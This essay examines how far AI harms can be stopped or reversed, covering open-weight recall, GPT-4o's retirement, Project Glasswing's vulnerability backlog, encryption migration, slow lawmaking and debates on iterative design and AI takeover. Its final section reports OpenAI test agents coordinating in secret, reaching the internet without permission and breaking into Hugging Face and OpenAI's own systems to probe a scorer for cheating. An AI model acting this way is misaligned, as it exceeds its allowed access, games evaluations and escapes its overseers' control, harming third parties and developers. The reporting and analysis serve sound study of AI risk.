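Preventing a repeat on Grok depends largely on what X and xAI choose to allow. It is much harder to stop people from making the same images elsewhere, because they can use models that run on their own computers.

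### Why nobody can recall open weights

One of these models is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway published in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the collection of web images used to train it contained more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. Runway removed the model from Hugging Face in August 2024 and described this as the planned retirement of a model it no longer maintained.

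By then the model had been public for 22 months. People had copied it and built thousands of variants, and some uploaded new copies of the original. Removing the official copy made the model slightly less convenient to obtain but did not affect the copies people had already downloaded.

A developer that releases a model's weights often doesn't know who has downloaded them and can't make those people keep its safeguards. The developer of a hosted model usually filters requests and answers, has staff look for suspicious accounts, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Only the effect of that training remains in downloaded weights, and anyone who can train the model further can weaken it. The developer can attach a licence that forbids misuse, but this is unlikely to deter someone who already intends to commit a crime.

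This makes the work done before release far more important. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. They used automatic filters to remove text on topics related to biological weapons, then trained several models on the remaining text. Each model had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

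The team then trained the models on the missing subject, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of this training, more than ten times as much as models treated with methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. The filtered models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

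This is one of the more encouraging results on open weights, because it gives developers a precaution that keeps working after they lose control of the model. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the request, so connecting the model to a search engine might undo much of the benefit. The result also may not hold for far larger models, which may work out missing facts from what they do know. Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge, so it wouldn't have prevented the Grok images, which required only an ability to draw clothes and bodies.

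Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. The altered model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and OpenAI released the weights. This is the right kind of test for an open model, because other people can make their own altered versions once the weights are public. However, it can only cover the methods of alteration known at the time.

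### Replacing a model that companies have adopted

Even businesses that want to stop using an open model may be slow to remove it. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

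The chairs were arguing for restrictions, so "years" is better read as a warning than as a measurement. The time needed must vary a great deal. A company that uses a model to summarise emails could switch quickly, but one that has trained the model further on its own records and built software around its quirks would have to repeat that work and test the result. Replacement is at least possible for Airbnb, because a government can find the company and give it a deadline, but a government can't do that with everyone who has downloaded the file.

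The same report attributes the models' popularity to their low price, good performance and ease of customisation. Character.AI, for example, cut its costs by adapting open-weight models instead of building its own from scratch.

Openness also helps with correction in ways that a hosted service doesn't. Outside researchers can examine the weights for faults the developer missed. A hospital that finds an error in its copy can fix it without waiting for the developer to agree that the error matters. It can also keep using a version that works, even if the developer goes bankrupt, while a customer of a hosted service has to accept whatever the company does next.

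*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) used the term "marginal risk" for the danger an open model adds to what already exists, and found that most research on misuse had not measured it properly. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine or last year's open model, withholding a new one protects nobody. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government keep monitoring for risks that might justify restrictions.

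The argument from marginal risk is strong for most open releases but weak for a few. When ten comparable models are already in circulation, an eleventh adds little risk. But the first open model to give people a seriously dangerous ability would add nearly all of the risk, and its developer could not reverse the release after discovering the harm. Since open models tend to trail the best closed ones, developers can often learn about such dangers from closed models first. If criminals are misusing a hosted model in a new way, developers have a good reason not to publish the weights of any model that could be misused in the same way.

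### The retirement of GPT-4o

A hosted system avoids these problems only if its owner is willing to withdraw it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the older model, while others had grown attached to its warm manner and described its removal as losing a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring it back for paying customers, and OpenAI did so. He also said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

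GPT-4o then stayed available to paying customers for another six months. During that time, OpenAI published the clinicians' judgment that its new default model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. The Raine family's lawsuit also concerned GPT-4o. OpenAI could have turned off the older model at any time, but it kept selling access after its own experts had found a safer replacement.

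OpenAI reduced the danger without withdrawing GPT-4o. By October it was switching sensitive conversations to safer models, so a person in crisis who had chosen GPT-4o might get an answer from a different model. This correction depends on the detector recognising the crisis, and OpenAI had already found that its filters could underestimate how serious a message was.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the plan despite renewed protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. With 800 million weekly users, that could be as many as 800,000 people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because users on the free plan no longer could. After that date, outside software developers could still build on versions of GPT-4o for a while,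 and some business customers kept it until April.

OpenAI therefore removed GPT-4o from ordinary use 190 days after it first tried. The obstacles were commercial and human, and two weeks' notice with a familiar alternative was eventually enough. This is fairly reassuring for hosted systems, but it was an easy test because GPT-4o had several close substitutes, most of its users had already moved on, and OpenAI wanted to retire it. The company did not present the retirement as a safety measure, so the episode gives little evidence of whether a developer would withdraw its most profitable model because of a suspected danger.

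The people most attached to GPT-4o were the most likely to suffer from losing it, and perhaps also from continuing to use it. OpenAI could have avoided some of this harm by noticing the attachment earlier, when fewer people were attached. It could also have given notice the first time it removed the model, as Character.AI did when it reduced in stages the time minors could spend on its service.

Dependence would be harder to undo where an organisation has dismissed the staff who did the work, or where schools have designed several years of teaching around a system. Switching off the model takes no longer, but finding and training people to replace it might take years, and the organisation or school would have to work without it in the meantime.

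### The four acts in each case

In the three hosted cases, the company's decisions caused most of the delay in stopping the source of the harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer make such decisions, so it has to take precautions before release. The harm already done was poorly repaired in every case, even when a company acted quickly.

| | Stopping the cause | Containing the spread | Repairing the injury | Preventing a repeat |
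|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to chatbot users | Partial. OpenAI cut bad responses by 65 to 80 percent; Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors about 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death | Deleting chats may leave traces in models trained on them | Impossible for a death; some families settled, but the bankruptcy leaves later claimants in doubt | Partial. OpenAI added new tests; other companies' apps remain available |
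| Sexualised images made with Grok | Possible within hours; X took 16 days from the start of the sampled period, and the block still had gaps | Platforms must remove covered images within 48 hours of a request, but can't retrieve saved copies | Weak. The Take It Down Act gives victims no right to damages | Possible on Grok; not on image models that people run themselves |
| Open weights | Impossible for copies already downloaded | Hosting sites can remove copies and deter casual users | Depends on finding whoever misused the model | Mostly before release, by filtering training data and testing altered versions |
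| Dependence on GPT-4o | Possible at once; took 190 days in ChatGPT | The model stayed on OpenAI's computers; the attachment had already formed | Notice and substitutes helped; some users still felt a loss | Partial. Tests for emotional reliance may catch the next such model |

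## How fast defenders and institutions can adapt

When a developer can't take back an AI capability, other people can still make it less dangerous. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this societal adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. The measures can help people avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If hackers could use AI to break into a hospital's software, for example, the threat of prosecution may deter some of them, repairing the software will stop others, and backups will limit the damage from the rest.

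Defenders usually get some time to adapt. A new AI ability is expensive when it first appears, so only a few companies have it, but the cost of reproducing it then falls quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in frontier models and its wide availability. She thinks it often takes a couple of years for a task that needs a world-class computing cluster to become possible on a good laptop. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

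This gives a test of whether society can catch up with a particular capability:

time to find the weak points + time to build defences + time to install them < adaptation buffer

Society can gain more time to adapt by delaying the spread of a dangerous ability, or by forecasting the ability and starting work before it arrives. Toner supports both, but she opposes trying to stop the spread permanently, because a government would have to watch more people as the ability became cheaper.

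Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, and she thinks society's chances are poor if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval. She limits the argument to people misusing AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI system that escaped control, because societies have long experience with criminals getting better tools but none with machines more capable than people.

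Adapting in time is also harder to do repeatedly than once. A stronger model starts a new buffer period for defenders to prepare in, often before they have finished the work from the last one, and much of that work falls on the same people.

### Giving defenders Mythos Preview first

Computer security provides the best evidence so far, because Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start and published figures on what they did with it. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, rather than releasing it to the public. On 2 June it announced plans to add about 150 more organisations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

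Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update dated 22 May, that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. By then, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws of all kinds in its most important systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before.

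Companies that own their code and employ people to maintain it can evidently fix it quickly. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code.

Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and alter. Volunteers often maintain it, and much of the internet runs on it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself and keeps a public count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the count on 2 November.

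| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to projects | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and projects patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to deal with the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic stopped looking for more.

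The backlog probably looks worse than it is. Projects sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for the fix itself and may miss it. Some of the reported flaws are also not real. Anthropic sometimes sends unchecked reports when maintainers (the people who look after a project) ask for them. It had sent 1,129 of these by May. When VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) appeared, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had assessed 25 of 34 reports from one later batch. They rejected 19 and rated the other six low in severity.

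VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, calls the results "damning" and counts only 217 repairs, compared with Anthropic's 629. The difference comes mostly from definitions. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which a project has published a fix, while VulnCheck counts those marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. On either count, projects have fixed a small minority of the flaws Anthropic reported. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*).

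### Why finding flaws is faster than fixing them

An AI model can scan a software project for security flaws in hours, but a person then has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By October the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic has since offered free scans to projects that sign up. This may help those projects, but VulnCheck objects that it moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers.

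Most of the people who check and patch flaws in JavaScript projects, which produce much of the code behind websites, are unpaid. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many of these projects, stopped all its security operations from 17 September to 6 October so that its volunteers could rest, and no emergency came up in that time. It still published 34 flaws in September, its highest monthly number up to then (Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*). A defence that depends on volunteers is fragile because they need time off, and funding maintainers would probably do more to help defenders keep up than a better scanner would.

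In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. By then, projects had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. The average leaves out flaws that are still unpatched, so the typical time is probably longer.

After a project publishes a patch, its users still have to install it. By convention, a researcher keeps a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update. AI may make this secrecy less useful. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. If so, a published patch can help attackers exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the patch.

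### Whether the head start was long enough

Nobody knows exactly when the buffer for Mythos Preview ends. Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by less than a year, and the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Counted from 7 April, those lags would mean an open model of similar strength arrives between July 2026 and April 2027. Both estimates concern general ability, and hacking skill may spread faster or slower.

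Attackers may not have to wait for open weights. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). On the same day Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Developers now rely on safeguards to keep the public from using such models' dangerous abilities, but the AI Security Institute's testers have got past every safeguard they tried.

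Defenders seem to agree that they have little time. In August, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies had signed a letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants would be among the targets. Some signatories sell security products and so benefit from alarm, but they also run many of the systems at risk.

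By the test above, large software companies have probably used the buffer well, while volunteer projects are far from finishing. One reason to worry less is that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may never have been much use to attackers, or defenders may have fixed the useful ones in time. We can't infer much from this count about flaws that remain secret and unpatched, which a strong open model could help an attacker find again.

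The head start was still worth having. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April without adequate safeguards, attackers would have gained access at the same time as defenders, and attackers need only one flaw they can exploit.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic (2026)). These weaknesses will take longer to fix. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and bank logins private and proves that a website or piece of software is genuine. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government first, and have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods.

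A replacement already exists. The US standards body NIST has approved post-quantum algorithms, designed to resist possible future quantum computers. The algorithms use different mathematics and, according to the companies, do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier.

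Other organisations have been working to much later dates. An order that President Trump signed in June gives US agencies until 2035 to complete the change to quantum-resistant encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). Google's target is 2029. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up immediately. New purchases for those networks must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, but existing equipment will take longer, and some can't be updated (Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

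Two AI companies with modern systems and excellent engineers think they can change their encryption in about seven months, a job the US government expects to take years. A water company with 15-year-old control equipment will probably be closer to the government's timeline. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to hurry, but recommended a "measured approach" for most others. This seems right, because a rushed change to encryption can lock people out of working systems.

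Even the fastest change would come too late for some information. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material to read when they can. A hospital that switches to the new standards next year protects the records it sends from then on, but not copies made before the switch. The test is therefore stricter for long-lived secrets. If a record must stay private for 20 years, defenders have to replace its encryption at least 20 years before anyone can break it.

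The companies found the weaknesses before releasing the models, which is much better than learning about them from an attack. They argue that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. They have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, perhaps for good reason, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the time defenders gained has already passed.

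Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to prepare. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't tell people which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. He warns that panic is an expensive way to carry out major upgrades. A bank that doesn't know which algorithm is at risk can't tell which of its thousands of systems to fix first. There is good reason to withhold the methods, since they would help attackers directly. The case for withholding the algorithms' names is less clear, because rival researchers already know from the announcement that there is something to find.

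Researchers are also using AI to test the replacements. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, although no working system depended on it (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). A few days before the December announcement, the company published separate work that slightly lowered its long-term confidence in the mathematics behind two of the new standards, though it said the work posed no practical threat.

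In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world is replacing its encryption anyway, so researchers can find the weak candidate replacements before billions of devices depend on them. His argument holds as long as AI doesn't undermine all the candidates. The safest response is to design systems so that operators can easily replace the encryption, an approach security specialists call crypto-agility. David Collingridge would have approved of this approach because it limits the damage from a mistake.

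### Laws and model generations

Laws adapt even more slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI might go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. He welcomes policymakers' first moves but worries that they are "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

The dates support his claim, although some legislatures have been faster than others. For each set of duties, the table shows OpenAI's leading model when lawmakers first proposed them and when they take effect.

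| Duties | Proposed | Take effect | OpenAI's leading model, at proposal and at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and education | April 2021 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | GPT-3; unknown |
| EU AI Act, makers of general-purpose models | 2022 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | GPT-3.5; o3 |
| California's SB 53 | Early 2025 | January 2026 | o1; GPT-5.2 |
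| New York's RAISE Act | Early 2025 | January 2027 | o1; GPT-6.2, unless a newer model arrives first |

The European Commission designed its proposal for the AI Act around systems built for one purpose, such as sorting job applications, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most duties for high-risk systems were to apply two years later. But standards bodies fell behind on the technical standards that companies would need for compliance, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Those duties now start in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act, or in August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys.

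A shortage of people to do detailed technical work caused much of the delay, as it did with software repairs. Agreeing that employers should test hiring software for accuracy is much easier than deciding how they should do it.

California moved much faster. Its governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later, and the law took effect three months after that. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York passed a similar law, as did Illinois in 2026. These duties don't depend on what a particular model can do, so they apply to each new generation without amendment. The tradeoff for this speed is that the duties mostly produce information, so a developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

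Amodei accepts some responsibility for this. He says Anthropic campaigned for disclosure laws because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, including government power to block a release. Such rules could help his company against smaller rivals, but they would also limit its own products, and the dates in the table support his complaint whatever his motives.

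Courts and regulators can sometimes apply old laws to new systems without waiting for a legislature, which is an advantage of general rules over specific ones. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, for example, the judge used ordinary product law. But the judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed came 15 months after the death of Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer.

### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

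Narayanan and Kapoor would object that all this measures the wrong speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from the slow process of changing how organisations work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Hospitals, courts and banks have even more reason to be careful, since errors there can do serious harm and the law often requires caution. If AI affects society only as fast as institutions change, those institutions have decades to adapt.

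*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restates the argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, which leaves many chances to intervene between a new ability and its effects. It argues that this would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves, because many limits on what AI can do lie outside the technology. It also points out that "normal" does not mean harmless, since earlier general-purpose technologies caused plenty of damage.

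The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published the original essay, also published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which argues against drastic measures. The paper accepts that people may misuse AI but emphasises how much effort it takes to control a dangerous technology. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even so, governments could enforce the limits to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner also uses the uranium comparison, explaining that AI would be harder to control because the resources needed for a given AI ability keep shrinking.

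The view that AI is adopted slowly enough for society to adapt is convincing for many of its effects on work and public services. A hospital board won't reorganize its emergency department just because a new model scored well on a test. The view is less convincing for individual users, who don't need a board's approval. Many ChatGPT users were discussing their most private problems with it before anyone had studied the effects.

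The view that slow adoption protects people is weakest when it comes to attackers. A criminal doesn't need a procurement process, a safety case or trained staff, and can accept a tool that fails nine times out of ten. Slow institutions make this worse, because a hospital that takes five years to adopt AI may also take five years to replace its old encryption. Slow adoption protects people from harm caused by an organisation's own use of AI, but it delays the defence against harm caused by someone else's.

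Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this, since they recommend spending on resilience and expect AI to help defenders too. Mozilla's repairs are a good example. The two disagree with Amodei less than it seems, because all three want stronger defences. But Amodei thinks society has a year or two to build them, and he wants governments to be able to hold back a model that arrives too soon.

### What drugs and pollutants suggest

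Other fields have much longer records of how quickly people discover harm after a product is in use. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new medicines for a median of 11.7 years. The agency later took action over a new safety problem with 71 of them (32 percent). It issued 59 safety communications and added 61 boxed warnings, its most serious kind, and companies withdrew three medicines. Half of the affected medicines had been on sale for more than 4.2 years before the first action.

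All of these medicines had passed clinical trials, so careful testing missed or underestimated problems in a third of them. This supports the argument that no test before release finds everything, but also the argument for better tests, because medicines that the agency approved early, on limited evidence, had about twice the rate of later problems. Regulators usually responded by changing the advice to doctors, so most medicines could stay on sale.

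If AI's harms also took 4.2 years to appear, we would know little about them yet. Even the first version of ChatGPT only turned four on 30 November 2026.

The comparison with drugs fails in several ways, though, most of which make AI's harms harder to manage. A pill keeps the same chemistry for decades, so evidence from its fourth year still applies in its tenth, while developers replace AI models within months. Doctors report side effects to a central agency, but nobody keeps a similar record for chatbots. Hackers also study AI to find new ways of hurting people, a problem drugs don't have. But a popular model reaches more people in a week than most medicines do in years, which can expose problems sooner. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days.

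The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) reviewed 14 hazards and found that in most cases somebody had given a reasonable warning long before governments acted. Governments lacked the will or incentive to act more than they lacked knowledge. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban all asbestos until 1999. Governments acted much faster on the gases that damage the ozone layer, agreeing to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, 13 years after scientists first warned about them.

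In the agency's second volume (2013), Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the common objection that societies also waste a lot of effort on false alarms. Of 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, they judged only four to be genuine false alarms: a 1976 swine flu scare, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. Most of the others were real risks or cases where scientists still disagreed.

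This is good evidence that people accuse regulators of overreacting more often than the facts justify, but we can't use it to estimate how often a new warning about AI will prove correct. The agency chose its 14 hazards for the lessons people could draw from them, and Hansen and Tickner started from a list of complaints rather than a random sample of warnings. Their count also leaves out products that nobody developed because the rules looked too strict, the loss that most worries defenders of rapid release.

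The biggest difference between asbestos and AI is how fast they change. Asbestos in 1999 was the same mineral that Deane had described a century earlier, so the late ban still removed the right substance. If a government took only five years to regulate a language model, the developer would probably have withdrawn that model by then, and people would be using much stronger ones that the rule might not fit.

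## Whether learning from failure works when one failure could be catastrophic

Repairs, new tests and new laws come after a failure, so they depend on people surviving it with the power to act. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment also assumes that AI improves continuously, meaning that abilities grow in steps small enough for people to keep up with and that a fix for one system will still work on a stronger one. But fixes can stop working even when abilities grow smoothly. A boy who grows a few centimetres a year will one day be able to overpower his father, and his father's old ways of keeping him in line will then stop working.

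### The argument against relying on trial and error

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) accepts that trial and error works well in most technical fields. He argues that if it also works for AI, people will probably find the faults and survive. If AI kills everyone, trial and error must have failed somewhere, so he thinks safety researchers should concentrate on the ways it could fail. Someone could accept this advice and still think such a failure unlikely.

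Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reprints a note in which they divide AI development into "Before" and "After" the point at which an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to align the system Before, and they get no second attempt if the alignment fails After, in conditions they could never test.

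Together these works give an argument with four premises:

1. AI's abilities may grow faster than people can find and fix its faults.
2. The most dangerous faults may stay hidden until they cause a disaster.
3. Fixes that work on weaker systems may fail on a system able to overpower people.
4. People could not stop such a system or recover from what it did.

If all four are true, developers can't rely on learning from failure once systems become that strong. According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

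**Gradual gains.** Critics of the argument reply that AI will probably keep improving step by step, which gives developers many chances to correct it. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the plan that goes with this view, which is to improve companies, regulation and research now, and decide what to do next when truly dangerous AI is closer and easier to understand. MIRI considers these improvements far too weak, and doesn't expect a clear enough warning to justify waiting. Even gradual progress can be too fast if developers have too few chances to find and fix faults before a system is strong enough to do irreparable harm.

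Much of Wentworth's essay is about hidden faults. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. They fix some errors but stop the software from reporting others, so customers still have problems that the executive no longer sees. Wentworth thinks training a model on people's ratings has a similar effect, because it favours any fault the raters overlook. He also mentions leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did harm that only decades of use could reveal.

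But serious faults often give some warning. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, although OpenAI had trained the model partly on their approval. *A non-review* accepts that an AI with a 10 percent chance of taking over might try if it expected stronger systems to come later. People might then survive the attempt and learn from it, though they still wouldn't have seen how a system behaves when it is almost certain to win. Wentworth also seems too pessimistic about training on ratings, which removes some faults as well as hiding others.

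**Weaker systems as test subjects.** Amodei thinks people can learn a lot about stronger AI models from today's, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But developers can learn from many experiments and still get only one attempt at a system whose failure could be catastrophic. For example, NASA tested its equipment on Earth and landed Viking 1 on Mars at the first try in 1976. The Soviet Union's first Mars lander had crashed five years earlier, without killing anyone.

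*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and carefully work towards one that fully accepts correction. It takes the possibility seriously but calls trying to build a superintelligence of this kind reckless and likely to fail.

**Other AI systems as defenders.** A dangerous AI would probably not be the only capable one. People could use other AI systems to watch it, warn people about it and repair the damage it did. Wentworth doubts that people could judge the warnings. He imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, another tells him that it helps people see distant places, and he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. The defence would also fail if the other systems helped the dangerous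 one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI ran the models as agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. It left out many of the safeguards in its products to measure the models' full ability. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public, played a smaller part.

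Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, later studied the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

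The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to cheat. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but their written reasoning showed that they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers. They were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

The agents had been communicating for two months by then. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

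| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the activity, and they decide the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff investigate an outage that the agents caused and remove their access |
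| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents and then to their link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore didn't learn that its agents were responsible until nine days after the break-in began, when Hugging Face had already stopped it. Before then, on 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

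The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys, some internal data and four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Agents also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used someone's account on another service.

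After Hugging Face cut the agents off, they kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. They gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including some credentials for its security monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

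OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to stop the test. It shut down ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the prototype's model family. On 29 July it found and shut down another version. Every copy was on computers OpenAI controlled, yet it needed nine days after understanding the incident to stop the last one it found.

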